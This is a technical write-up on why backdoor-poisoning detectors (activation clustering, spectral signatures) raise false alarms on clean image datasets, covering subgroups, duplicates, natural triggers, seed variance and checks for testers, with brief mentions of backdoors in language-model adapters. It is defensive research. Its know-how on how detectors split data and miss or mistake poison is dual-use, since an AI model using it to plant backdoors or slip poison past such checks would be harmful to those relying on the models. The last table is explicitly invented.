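Tamang's poisoned CIFAR-10 runs also provide evidence about clean classes, since an attack on the airplane class leaves the other nine free of poison. Guo and colleagues report the clean classes of a poisoned dataset separately from the classes of a clean dataset.

Separating the rates makes it easier to see how much data each one is based on. For each type of attack on handwritten digits, Guo and colleagues planned to test 16 poisoning rates for each of ten target classes. If every attack had worked, that would have given 160 poisoned training sets, with 1,440 unpoisoned classes in total. Their clean-data rate is an average over the ten classes of the benign training set.

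In Tamang's study, clustering probably raised no false alarms in 135 class-runs on the clean classes of the poisoned datasets, compared with at least two in 50 class-runs on clean data. At 10% poisoning, it flagged no image in any class with any seed, which covers 45 of the 135 class-runs. At 1% and 5%, the evidence is indirect. Every image that the stricter rule flagged in those ten runs was poisoned. That rule flagged some images in both of the clean-data runs that raised an alarm, so it would probably also have flagged some if there had been a false alarm in one of the nine clean classes.

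The difference could be due to chance. If false alarms were equally likely in all 20 CIFAR-10 runs, and exactly two runs had one, both would fall among the five clean runs about one time in 19. Nobody planned the comparison in advance, and the nine classes were slightly smaller in the poisoned datasets because the attacker had moved some of their images to the airplane class. Whatever the reason, a tester with only the 15 attack runs would have had no sign that the detector could flag 3% of a clean dataset.

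### Is PneumoniaMNIST really safer?

Five runs per dataset are too few to conclude that activation clustering gives false alarms on photographs but not on chest X-rays. The detector makes a separate decision for each class, so five runs give 50 class-runs on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but only ten on PneumoniaMNIST.

If each CIFAR-10 alarm came from one class, the rate is 2 in 50, or 4%. At the same rate, the chance of seeing no alarm in ten class-runs is

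$$(1 - 0.04)^{10} \approx 0.66$$

PneumoniaMNIST would therefore have about a two-in-three chance of raising no false alarms even if its classes were as prone to them as those of CIFAR-10. If two classes caused each alarm, the false-alarm rate per class-run would be 8%, and the chance of no alarms would still be 43%. Tamang would have needed 25 seeds on PneumoniaMNIST to examine as many class-runs as on CIFAR-10.

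This calculation assumes that class-runs are independent, but the ten classes in one run share a network, and every run uses the same photographs. If one CIFAR-10 class is especially prone to uneven splits, the 4% is an average of one class with a high rate and nine with lower rates. PneumoniaMNIST has only two classes, so whether either is prone to uneven splits is partly luck, and more seeds would not change which classes it has.

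A false alarm could also remove much more of the data on PneumoniaMNIST than on CIFAR-10. The pneumonia class makes up about three quarters of the dataset, so if it fell just under the guard, the detector would flag up to 1,222 of the 4,708 X-rays, or 26%, compared with at most 3.5% for one CIFAR-10 class. An alarm in the normal class could flag up to another 9%. Five runs without a flag are therefore little reassurance.

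### How far the CIFAR-10 result carries

The study has one author and tests one small network, trained briefly. The network misclassifies more than a fifth of the test images, so it has probably learned many training images poorly too, and these might form a separate cluster within a class. Longer training could remove that cluster or replace it with another.

A better network does not seem to prevent false alarms, though. Qi and colleagues used the same 35% guard on ResNet18, and their published average and standard deviation imply that at least four of their 30 clean class-runs raised alarms. That is a higher rate than Tamang's 2 in 50, if one class caused each of Tamang's alarms. The two studies differ in the network, the length of training and the layer they inspect, so we can't tell which of these raised the rate. With so few alarms in either study, the difference may also be due to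 chance.

Tamang's runs also don't show which random choices matter, because each seed fixes both the network's training and the PCA that compresses its activations. Seeds 0 and 1 might have produced unusual networks, or ordinary networks whose activations the detector happened to compress and split unevenly. The second possibility is plausible for seed 0, where 20 images may have decided the outcome.

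## Finding what in the clean images caused the flags

Tamang guessed that near-duplicate photographs or visual subclasses might explain the false alarms on clean CIFAR-10. Wrong labels, rare images, natural features that work like triggers, and the network itself could also make a clean class look poisoned. The number of flagged images helps sort these explanations. The two alarms covered 1,499 and 1,731 images, so a fault that affects 50 images in a class is unlikely to have produced either of them alone. Spectral signatures is more sensitive to small groups because it fills a quota with the highest-scoring images, which can include a few dozen odd photographs.

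### Visual subgroups inside a label

A network often separates two kinds of image that share a label, even though the labels don't require it. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of clean CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplane with dog and automobile with frog, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. For each merged class, they took the activations just before the output, compressed them to two numbers per image with t-SNE (a method that keeps neighbouring points together), and ran k-means with two clusters. The clusters matched the original classes so closely that a linear classifier trained on the cluster labels reached more than 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test set, about the same as the network reaches with the true labels.

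Activation clustering also sorts by label, compresses and splits in two. Each merged class contains equal numbers of two original classes, so the detector would find a split of about 50/50, and a rule that flags clusters smaller than 35% of the class would not flag either group. A silhouette rule might, because the two groups are well separated. If a fifth of the images in a merged class were dogs and the rest airplanes, the size rule would flag the dogs.

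t-SNE can exaggerate gaps between groups, but the result does not depend on it. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu also measured average squared distances between the uncompressed activations. Images from the same original class were closer to each other than to the other class in their pair, even at the end of training.

Longer training does not remove the subgroups. When training continues after a network classifies every training image correctly, the activations of each label shrink towards a single point, an effect known as neural collapse. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu observed this but still found two subgroups within the shrunken cloud of activations after 1,000 passes through the data. The shrinking wouldn't prevent false positives either, because reducing all distances by the same factor doesn't change how k-means splits the activations, the minority share or the silhouette score.

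They also prove a version of the result for a small network with one hidden layer. Its inputs come from four groups, each scattered around its own mean $\mu$ of length $\tau$. Two groups have the label +1 and two have −1. For small inputs each neuron outputs a third of the cube of its input. If we ignore the scatter, one training step with step size $\eta$ changes the match between a neuron's weights $w$ and the mean of a +1 group by

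$$\Delta(w \cdot \mu) = \frac{\eta\,\tau^2}{8}\,(w \cdot \mu)^2$$

The match grows at a rate proportional to its square, so a neuron that starts out slightly better matched to one +1 group specialises in that group, even though both groups have the same label. The trained network then gives similar hidden activations to images within a group and quite different activations to images from the two groups. The proof assumes far more input dimensions than images, so it illustrates a mechanism but can't predict how far sedans and SUVs will separate in CIFAR-10.

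Airplanes and dogs are an extreme pair. For a more natural test, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu used CIFAR-100, whose 100 kinds of object are grouped into 20 official broad classes, each with five kinds of equal size. In the class "vehicles 1", the network mixed bicycles with motorcycles but kept them apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. If k-means separated the bicycles and motorcycles from the rest, the minority share would be 40%, just above the guard. If it separated only one kind, the share would be 20%, and the detector would flag all 500 of those clean photographs.

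A tester can check whether a subgroup caused an alarm by changing its size. Suppose the minority cluster holds 1,700 of 5,000 automobiles and most of them seem to be SUVs. If the subgroup explains the split, removing half of those 1,700 images and retraining should lower the minority share to about 20%. If the share stays near 34%, k-means is probably splitting the class by some other feature.

### The same operation, used to find neglected images

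Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, cluster activations to find kinds of image that a classifier does badly on and that nobody has labelled. Their method, GEORGE, trains a network on the broad labels, compresses the activations from just before the output and clusters each class. It then trains a new network to do as well as possible on whichever cluster it handles worst, whereas a poisoning detector that found the same cluster would delete it.

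Sohoni and colleagues ran the clustering step with several seeds on four poison-free datasets and counted how often it recovered known subclasses. The last column of this table is calculated from their figures. If a subclass makes up a share $s$ of its class, a cluster contains a fraction $R$ of the subclass (recall), and a fraction $P$ of the cluster belongs to the subclass (precision), then the cluster holds a share $sR/P$ of the class.

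| Class | Hidden subclass | Subclass share | Runs that found it | Approximate cluster share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 5 to 9, with most 8s removed | 8s | 1.2% | 80% | 2% |
| Water birds | photographed on land | 5% | 100% | 24% |
| Land birds | photographed on water | 5% | 100% | 14% |
| Benign skin lesions | lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 70% | 27% |
| Benign skin lesions | images without a coloured patch | 48% | 100% | 29% |
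| Blond faces | men | 6% | 100% | 38% |

The published precision and recall are minimums the clusters had to exceed, so the shares are rough, but five of the six are below 35%. A detector that treated these clusters as suspicious would flag clean images in every class except the blond faces.

Activation clustering would not find exactly these clusters, because GEORGE uses a different compression method and sets the number of clusters automatically. Sohoni and colleagues tried ordinary k-means and found that it often missed small groups, even well-separated ones. With only two clusters, k-means would probably group the rare 8s with other digits.

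The column of runs matters when comparing seeds because a subclass can exist in the images and still show up in only some of the trained networks. The images were the same in every run, but the cluster of biopsy cases appeared in 70% of runs, and the 7s split into two groups with different handwriting in 60%. Tamang's alarms, which occurred with two seeds out of five, fit this pattern.

### Rare and atypical photographs

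A network trained for average accuracy can do badly on a rare kind of image without losing much overall. On the bird photographs, ordinary training gave 97.3% accuracy overall but 63.3% on the worst subclass. Sohoni and colleagues argue that such a gap makes a subclass easier to separate, because the activations of images that are misclassified more often must lie further towards the wrong side of the boundary between classes. A large gap isn't necessary, though, since Yang, Steinhardt and Hu found separate subgroups on which the network did equally well.

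Spectral signatures is especially likely to flag images from a rare group. Suppose a group makes up 20% of a class and its mean activations are a distance $d$ from those of the other images. The class mean is then $0.8d$ from the small group's mean and $0.2d$ from the large group's. The detector squares these distances, so a typical image in the small group scores 16 times as high as a typical image in the large one. This holds only if the direction of greatest spread runs between the two groups, which is less likely when the small group is very rare, because it then adds little to the spread.

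Rare images trigger a clustering detector mainly when their class is already close to the guard, because a group of 250 images is too small to make up a cluster of 1,700.

To check whether flagged images are atypical, a tester can measure how isolated each one is. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, use a score called the simplified local outlier factor. For an image $q$, let $D_k(q)$ be the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and $N_k(q)$ the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. Then

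$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{D_k(q)}{D_k(o)}$$

If an image is 10 units from its sixteenth-nearest neighbour, and its neighbours are 5 units from theirs, the score is 2. An image in an evenly filled region scores about 1. The activations should come from a different network than the one the detector examined, because otherwise the check may only reproduce the detector's result.

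Training loss is a useful second measure. If the flagged images have a much higher loss than the rest of their class, the network probably hasn't learned them well, and longer training may change the split. More training is unlikely to remove the split if the flagged images are a rare group that the network has learned well but still represents separately from the rest of the class.

### Near-duplicate images

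Nearly identical photographs produce nearly identical activations, so k-means almost always puts them in the same cluster. Enough copies of one scene could form a tight cluster of their own. CIFAR-10 contains near-duplicates, but probably too few to explain Tamang's false alarms.

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, looked for copies of CIFAR-10 test images in the training set. They trained a small network and compared images by its average-pooled activations, scaled to length 1. They paired each test image with its nearest training image. A person then sorted the pairs, closest first, as exact duplicates, near-duplicates (the same shot with a shift or colour change, for example), very similar, or different, and stopped after 20 "different" pairs in a row. They found 286 duplicates of test images in the training set and 39 within the test set. None were exact copies.

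Barz and Denzler did not search for duplicates within the training set, which are the ones that matter for a detector, but they found that about 2.9% of test images have a close copy among the 50,000 training images. If the same rate holds within the training set, about 1,400 training images have a copy there, or 140 per class. Frogs had the most duplicates, 59 among 1,000 test images, which suggests about 300 among the 5,000 training frogs. Barz and Denzler also mention another group's estimate of 8% for test images overall, which would mean about 400 training images per class.

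Even the highest of these numbers is well below 1,499. The copies are mostly in pairs, each showing a different scene, so they don't form one group. Visual subclasses therefore look much more likely than duplicates, Tamang's other guess. Duplicates could still push a class past the guard if it is already very close, as one may have been with seed 0.

A tester can repeat the search for copies inside the flagged class, ignoring each image's match with itself, and compare how often flagged and unflagged images have a copy. If the difference is large, the next step is to retrain without the extra copies in one set of runs, and without the same number of randomly chosen images from that class in another. If the alarms stop only in the first set, the duplicates caused them.

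### Wrong labels

A truck mislabelled "automobile" resembles a dirty-label poisoned image without the trigger. Chen and colleagues found that poisoned digits had activations close to those of genuine digits from their original class. The mislabelled truck's activations may therefore be close to those of other trucks and far from those of most automobiles, especially if the network has not memorised the wrong label.

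The truck stands out only if the detector groups images by their dataset label. If the detector groups them by predicted label and the network classifies the image as a truck, it is grouped with the other trucks and looks ordinary.

Wrong labels would need to be very common to cause an alarm like Tamang's. In a class of 5,000 images, 1% wrong labels means 50 images, while a minority cluster of 1,499 is 30% of the class. Wrong labels matter more for spectral signatures, where those 50 images would fill a fifteenth of a quota of 750 if they all had high scores.

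A fair label check includes images that the detector did not flag. The tester mixes, say, 200 flagged images with 200 unflagged ones from the same class, hides the labels, and asks reviewers to name what they see. If the reviewers disagree with the dataset label on 20 flagged images and 2 unflagged ones, the detector is finding label errors. If they disagree on 4 of each, label errors don't explain the flags. Reviewers will sometimes misidentify tiny photographs too, so two reviewers are better than one.

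### Natural features that work like triggers

About half of the images of benign lesions in the skin-lesion dataset contain a brightly coloured patch, and the network in Sohoni and colleagues' study learned to use it. Images of benign lesions with and without the patch formed separate groups in the network's activations, and the network classified the ones with the patch very easily. No attacker added the patches, but they work like a backdoor trigger, which is also an easily spotted mark that predicts the label.

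Networks can also respond to trigger-like patterns that no training image contains in quite that form. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for such patterns in 56 models that others had trained in the ordinary way. For a simple patch, the search adjusts a mask $m$, which sets where the patch goes, and a pattern $\delta$, which sets what it looks like:

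$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \delta$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The search looks for a small mask and a pattern that make the model assign one chosen label to most altered images. Tao and colleagues found 315 of these natural backdoors. In one model, a patch covering 0.9% of the image made the model assign 94% of 50,000 test photographs to a single class. Across 20 CIFAR-10 models, patches worked on 88% of images on average.

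They trace the patterns mostly to the training data. Triggers they built on three CIFAR-10 models also worked on most of the other models they tried, usually on more than 70% of images, although those models had different architectures. Changing the training settings had a smaller effect.

Tao and colleagues also ran activation clustering on sets of clean images and on sets that included images with a natural trigger. The silhouette scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets with triggers. This is further evidence that a high silhouette score is a weak sign of poison, but it is a poor guide to how often a clean training class would score that high, because the images came from the ImageNet validation set, which has only 50 per class, and scores from such small groups vary a lot. The models had also never trained on the triggers, so there was no learned backdoor for the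 clustering to find.

Natural triggers limit what any detector can do with the training data alone. Suppose an attacker had pasted the coloured patches onto the benign lesions and produced files identical to the existing dataset. A detector that uses only the images, the labels and a network trained on them would have to return the same result in both cases, and would be wrong in one of them. To tell the cases apart, the defender needs other information, such as where the images came from or a trusted set of photographs taken without patches.

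A tester can check whether a shared feature acts as a trigger by copying it onto images from other classes and counting how many predictions change to the flagged class. The test needs a comparison, because a large piece of almost any image can change a prediction. When Tao and colleagues replaced half of an image with content from another class, nearly all predictions changed. A suitable comparison is a crop of the same size from an unflagged image in the flagged class.

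### The network, the layer and the pooling

A detector can find very different clusters in the same photographs depending on which network processes them. When Sohoni and colleagues replaced their own network's activations with those of a large pretrained network, the cluster that best matched the blond men went from 14% men to 93% men. By the same calculation as in the table, its size fell from about 38% of the class to about 4%. The first cluster would pass a 35% guard and the second would fail it.

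Short training can make subgroups more prominent. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu found that activations reflect the structure of the images early in training and the structure of the labels later. At one stage, networks trained with only five labels, or with twenty, still grouped CIFAR-10 images by their ten original classes. Tamang's network, trained for ten passes, may have been at a similar early stage. Yang and colleagues saw the subgroups in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, and the subgroups were more prominent at some learning rates and weight-decay settings than at others.

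To show how far training has progressed, a tester can report the measure of collapse that Yang, Steinhardt and Hu use:

$$\text{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\operatorname{Tr}\!\left( \Sigma_W\, \Sigma_B^{\dagger} \right)$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of activations within classes, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, a form of division for matrices. A value near zero means the activations within each class vary little compared with the distances between classes. If two clean controls have very different values, the detector was tested on them at different stages of training.

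Tamang's detector uses flattened activations, which can also create a split because, unlike averaged activations, they depend on where things are in the picture. Suppose one channel is 8 in the top-left corner for one photograph, 8 in the bottom-right corner for another, and zero everywhere else. The flattened rows are 11.3 units apart. After averaging over the 64 positions, both photographs have the value 0.125, so the distance is zero. The detector therefore receives different inputs for two photographs that the network, which classifies from the averages, can't distinguish.

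The tester can check whether the split came from the layout of the pictures without any new training, by rerunning the detector on the saved network using the 128 averages. If the alarm disappears, the layout probably caused the split. If the same images are grouped together again, the group is also present in the numbers the network uses.

### Why merged classes did not settle the question

Tests in both original papers seem to show that varied classes cause no trouble. Chen and colleagues poisoned their merged class of 7s, 8s and 9s with other digits, and they also poisoned the varied class of warning signs. Clustering separated poisoned from clean images with at least 99.9% accuracy in all five of their tests on mixed classes or mixed sources of poison. Tran and colleagues had similar success with their merged class of pets.

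These tests show that subgroups need not hide poison. They can't show what the detector does when there is no poison, because the poison takes up the only cut that k-means makes. A cut that separates a share $p$ of a class of $n$ images from the rest, with a distance $d$ between the two means, lowers the k-means total by

$$n\,p\,(1-p)\,d^2$$

$p(1-p)$ is about 0.13 for 15% poison and 0.21 for a natural subgroup that makes up 30% of the class. K-means therefore separates the poison instead of the subgroup if the poison is more than about 1.3 times as far from the rest of the class as the subgroup is. Without the poison, the best split separates the subgroup, which would explain the 30/70 split in Chen and colleagues' clean version of the merged digits.

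In a clean "pets" class, the subgroups would change which images the spectral detector flags but not how many, because its quota is fixed. The class has equal numbers of cats and dogs, so if the direction of greatest spread ran between them, the detector would flag extreme examples of both. If there were four times as many cats as dogs, it would flag mostly dogs.

Merging classes without adding poison is therefore a useful test, because the tester knows the subgroups in advance and can set their proportions, such as 50/50, 60/40 or 70/30. The proportion at which the detector starts to flag the smaller group shows how sensitive it is to ordinary variety within a class. Merging two animal classes would be a fairer test than merging airplanes with dogs, since real subgroups tend to resemble each other.

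### An order for the checks

The checks below start with those that need only saved results. Switching layers takes little computation but comes last, because the tester first needs to know which group of images to look for.

1. **Counts per class.** Compare the flagged images and the minority shares by class and seed, as with Tamang's runs. Repeated alarms in the same class point to the photographs, and alarms in different classes near the guard point to the network or the threshold.
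2. **Image mosaics.** Make a grid of small images from each of the two clusters, plus a pair of grids from a random split of the class. Chen and colleagues used mosaics to show that a cluster labelled as speed limits consisted of stop signs with sticky notes. They also averaged the images in each cluster, which works well for digits but would probably turn varied photographs into a blur. People can find a theme in almost any grid, so a second person should try to tell the real clusters from the random ones.
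3. **Duplicate search.** Look for nearest neighbours within the class and compare how common copies are among flagged and unflagged images.
4. **Label check.** Have people name a mixed sample of flagged and unflagged images without seeing the labels.
5. **Reclassification after retraining.** Run exclusionary reclassification on the cluster. A low score can mean that the images are mislabelled, poisoned, or the only examples of their kind. Chen and colleagues' merged digits passed, but the new network recognised only 62% of the removed images, compared with 86% or more for five of the six single digits. One possible reason is that the cluster held most examples of one digit, so the network had little left to learn it from.
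6. **Another layer.** Run the detector on pooled activations or a neighbouring layer and see whether the same images separate again.

For text, Chen and colleagues replaced the mosaic with a list of each cluster's main topics. In their poisoned film reviews, the attacker's signature was one of the leading words in the smaller cluster.

### When the "clean" data has something wrong with it

All of these checks treat the dataset as clean because nobody deliberately poisoned it, which is a weak assumption for data collected from the web. Huang and colleagues examined CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned images from web pages, of which they could still download 2.3 million. They trained a CLIP model, which learns to match images with captions, ranked the images with a refined version of the local outlier score, and inspected the highest-ranked ones by hand.

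Some flagged images were placeholders with the text "this image is no longer available", still paired with the captions of the missing photographs. Others were nearly identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, which appeared 798 times. A cake picture could look isolated despite its many copies because the method compares each image only with others in a random batch. A batch of 1,024 would contain fewer than one copy on average, so a cake picture would usually have no close neighbours.

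Huang and colleagues suspect that the cake had become an accidental trigger. They searched for a trigger in their own model and in a public one trained on a larger collection, and the patterns they recovered changed the predictions for 92% and 99% of test images, respectively. This is some evidence for their suspicion, but Tao and colleagues found effective patterns in many ordinary models using similar searches. A stronger test would be to remove the 798 copies, retrain, and see whether the cake pattern still works.

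Under the rule used for benchmarks, the placeholders and the cakes would all count as false positives. A tester can keep the false-positive rate as measured and report separately how many flagged images have a real fault. That count is only informative when compared with the count among unflagged images. If 30 of 200 flagged images are faulty and so are 28 of 200 unflagged ones, the detector is hardly better at finding faults than picking images at random.

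## Finding which random choice changes the result

Tamang's five clean runs used the same 50,000 photographs, but the detector flagged only two of them, so something random in the training or the detector must have caused the difference. A tester needs to know which, because the remedies differ. Repeating the clustering many times on saved activations takes little compute and can remove the clustering's randomness. Repeating the training takes much longer and only shows how much the result varies.

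### The random choices in one run

| Random choice | What it affects | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Where training begins | Seed |
| Data order | Which images share a batch, and when the network sees them | Seed |
| Augmentation | How the program crops or flips each image | Seed |
| Dropout | Which activations the network ignores at each training step | Seed |
| Hardware and low-level software | The order in which a graphics card adds numbers | Deterministic mode |
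| PCA solver | The directions that a randomised solver finds | Seed, or an exact solver |
| K-means starting centres | The split at which k-means stops | Seed, or many restarts |
| Subsampling | Which images the detector examines | Seed, or use every image |

Computers round after every addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$ in the last digit. A graphics card adds numbers from many parallel threads in whatever order they finish, so two runs with identical seeds can round differently. Deterministic mode prevents this but makes runs slower. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, reported about 15% extra time. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, found 1% to 85% extra time for common networks on one graphics card. On an older card, a small network with large filters took more than seven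 times as long.

Data order also affects rounding. Zhuang and colleagues put all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into a single batch, where their order makes no mathematical difference, and trained ten networks on a chip designed to give repeatable results. The networks still made different predictions.

In the detector, Tamang seeds the PCA, which matters only if the solver is randomised. A randomised solver finds the leading directions approximately, so if the tenth and eleventh have nearly the same variance, it may keep a different mixture of the two with each seed. Exact solvers avoid this. In the spectral stage, Tamang replaced one exact routine with another because the first ran out of memory on tables of about 5,000 by 8,192 numbers. The new routine may return a direction with the opposite sign, but the spectral score squares the position along it, so the flags should stay the same.

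K-means can stop at a poor split if its centres start in the wrong place. Suppose four images lie at the corners of a rectangle 3 units wide and 2 units high. Separating left from right gives a total squared distance to the cluster centres of 4, and separating top from bottom gives 9. If the two centres start at the midpoints of the top and bottom edges, each corner is 1.5 units from its own centre and 2.5 from the other, so no image changes cluster and the algorithm stops at 9. Running it from many starting points and keeping the lowest total usually solves the problem.

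### How much each choice changes a network

The main studies of these choices measured accuracy and predictions, not detector flags. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks for each source of randomness, changing only that source's seed between runs. They used a 14-layer residual network that reached 90.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 500 passes through the data.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two networks disagreed |
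|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Low-level graphics-card operations | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One starting weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The last row explains the others, because even changing one weight from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313 makes training proceed differently. Two networks that differed by such a change were 0.18 points apart in accuracy after the first pass and 10.42 points apart after the third, although both ended at about 90%. Any random choice that alters the weights at all therefore produces at least as much variation as a tiny change to one weight. Tiny changes had this effect in a network with a single hidden layer but not in a linear classifier.

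The pattern is weaker when training is short. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, trained thousands of CIFAR-10 networks with separate seeds for starting weights, data order and augmentation. After four passes, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.38 points when only the starting weights varied and 0.45 when everything varied. After 64 passes, the figures were 0.158 and 0.160. Jordan found that varying a single source gave less than the full variation below 16 passes and about all of it from 32 upwards. Tamang trained for ten passes, so the source of the randomness might matter more there than in most published work, though Tamang's network and recipe differed from Jordan's.

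The recipe also affects how sensitive training is to small changes. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a network at different points in training, changed the copy's weights slightly and trained both with identical randomness from then on. Changing a single weight at the start reliably made the two diverge. The same change had much less effect when made after only 0.5% of training. The Adam optimiser, which Tamang used, made training less stable, while larger batches and a slower increase in the learning rate at the start made it more stable. None of the settings they tried removed the instability at the start.

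Summers and Dinneen found that accuracy varied nearly as much when they introduced new seeds only after 50 of the 500 passes. Kwok and colleagues changed the weights once, whereas a new data order keeps disturbing the network until training ends, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The effects of separate sources of randomness are not additive. When Zhuang and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet, two networks gave different predictions for 14.89% of test images if only the seeded choices varied, and for 14.68% if only the hardware and software noise varied. When both varied, the figure was about the same or slightly higher. A tester therefore can't divide the variation into shares, such as 40% from data order and 60% from starting weights.

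Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reached the same conclusion on five tasks in image classification, image segmentation, language and biology. For each source of randomness, they trained with 200 different seeds and held the other sources fixed. They also ran 200 trainings with every seed fixed to measure numerical noise. Drawing a different sample of training data caused the most variance. Starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as data order.

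Training with five seeds on one fixed dataset doesn't measure the effect of changing the training images, which may be the largest source of variation for a defender who will receive other data. A tester can include this effect by training each network on a different random 90% of the images. Bouthillier and colleagues sampled with replacement, but that would work badly here because it puts exact copies of many images into the training set, and copies have nearly identical activations.

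Accuracy can vary much more for a single class than overall, which matters because detectors work one class at a time. Zhuang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of accuracy for a single CIFAR-10 class was up to four times that of overall accuracy. Most of this difference is probably due to each class having fewer test images. Jordan found that well-trained networks make nearly independent errors on different images. If so, accuracy for a class with a tenth of the test images should vary about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, times as much. The factor of four is therefore weak evidence that some classes are unusually sensitive to the seed.

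### How equal accuracy can hide different activations

Qi and colleagues describe a classifier as a feature extractor followed by one linear layer. Accuracy depends only on the linear layer's output, so the activations can vary a great deal without affecting it. Tamang's network averages the 8,192 activations that the detector receives into 128 numbers and combines these linearly into ten class scores. The predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, of which nine are independent. An image's activations can therefore vary along 8,183 of 8,192 independent directions without changing any probability.

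Suppose a network has two activations and uses only the first to recognise automobiles. In one trained network, sedans lie at (10, 0) and SUVs at (10, 6). In another, both lie near (10, 0). The two networks classify every automobile identically, but k-means separates sedans from SUVs in the first network and splits the class by some other difference in the second.

Reordering the same activations would not affect k-means, because it uses only the distances between images and reordering leaves those unchanged. Kwok and colleagues tested whether their diverging networks differed only in the order of their neurons. They measured how much the training loss rose along a straight line between the two networks' weights, then reordered one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible and measured again. The rise was no smaller, so the networks probably differed in more than neuron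 order.

They also compared the activations of the last block directly with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of the same images in two networks, one row per image, with the column means subtracted. The linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It equals 1 if one arrangement is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other, and it falls towards 0 as they become unrelated. Earlier and larger changes to the weights left the two networks' activations less alike.

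CKA suits this problem because it is unaffected by rotating or rescaling the activations, which also doesn't change how k-means can split them. A tester should compute it within one class, because over the whole dataset the measure is dominated by the large distances between classes, which any two accurate networks share.

If the detector sorts images by predicted label, as in Chen and colleagues' pseudocode, the seed can also change which images end up in each class. The effect should be small for a network that has learned nearly all its training images, but Tamang's network misclassified more than a fifth of test images. Sorting by dataset label avoids the problem.

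### Seeds in recent security studies

A defence's own randomness can also change its result. *TARE* (2026) describes tests of backdoor defences on models trained without any poison, to measure how much of a defence's effect is unrelated to a backdoor. For fine-tuning and three other defences, the result on one clean model predicted the result on another well, with average errors of 0.12 to 0.68. For four others, including Neural Cleanse, the defence's randomness made the errors about ten times as large (1.58 to 6.79).

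Sensitivity to the seed can differ sharply between methods in the same test. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise and BECON, two methods for making an open model resist harmful fine-tuning. In one attack setting, RepNoise's harmfulness score was 15.74 with the original seed and 44.35 and 36.91 with two more, while BECON's was 27.47, 24.61 and 24.57. Lower is better, so RepNoise beat BECON only with the original seed. A tester therefore can't assume that a detector is stable because another detector was stable on the same networks.

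Many studies can't separate the effects of different random choices because one seed controls several of them. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which covers backdoors in small add-ons to language models, a single seed selects the poisoned examples, sets the starting weights and shuffles the data. Tamang's seeds also control both the training and the PCA.

A tester can often separate the seeds later by editing the code. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that about 80% provide source code.

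### An experiment that separates the sources

The experiment starts with the cheapest comparison and leaves most of the retraining until last.

1. **Repeat a run exactly.** Train twice with every seed the same and compare the saved activations. If they differ, hardware noise is present, and it may change the result as much as a new seed would. Turn on deterministic mode if the extra time is affordable.
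2. **Repeat only the detector.** Keep one network's activations and rerun the PCA and k-means with new seeds. Vary the PCA seed and the k-means seed separately. This needs no training, but each CIFAR-10 run in Tamang's setting takes about 1.6 gigabytes to store (50,000 images, 8,192 numbers each, 4 bytes per number).
3. **Repeat only the training.** Fix the detector's seeds and train new networks, changing all the training seeds together.
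4. **Vary one training choice at a time.** Hold the data order and augmentation fixed and change only the starting weights, then hold the weights and change only the order, and so on.

Step 4 requires separate random-number generators. If one generator supplies both the starting weights and the data order, adding a layer to the network uses more random numbers, which also changes the data order.

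It also helps to repeat step 4 with two or three different settings of the fixed seeds. If the fixed data order happens to produce uneven splits, every choice of starting weights may appear to cause false alarms.

Step 4 may not single out a cause. Summers and Dinneen's results suggest that, after long training, changing any one random choice will vary the flags about as much as changing all of them. In that case, fixing only the data order won't stabilise the detector. Fixing every seed and turning on deterministic mode should make the run repeatable on one machine, but the resulting network is one of many possible ones and no more trustworthy than the others.

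Holding some random choices fixed helps a tester find which one changes the result, but to measure the false-positive rate itself, the tester should vary them all at once. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend randomising as many sources of variation as possible because this gives a more precise estimate of average performance.

### Reading a table of training and clustering seeds

The numbers below are invented. They give the minority share of one CIFAR-10 class for each of five training runs, with the detector run four times on each network's saved activations. Shares at or below the 35% guard are in bold.

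| Training seed | Clustering seed 0 | Clustering seed 1 | Clustering seed 2 | Clustering seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **34.6%** | **34.6%** | **34.5%** | **34.6%** |
| 1 | **30.0%** | **30.1%** | **30.0%** | **30.1%** |
| 2 | 41.2% | 41.2% | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| 3 | 36.1% | **34.8%** | 36.0% | **34.9%** |
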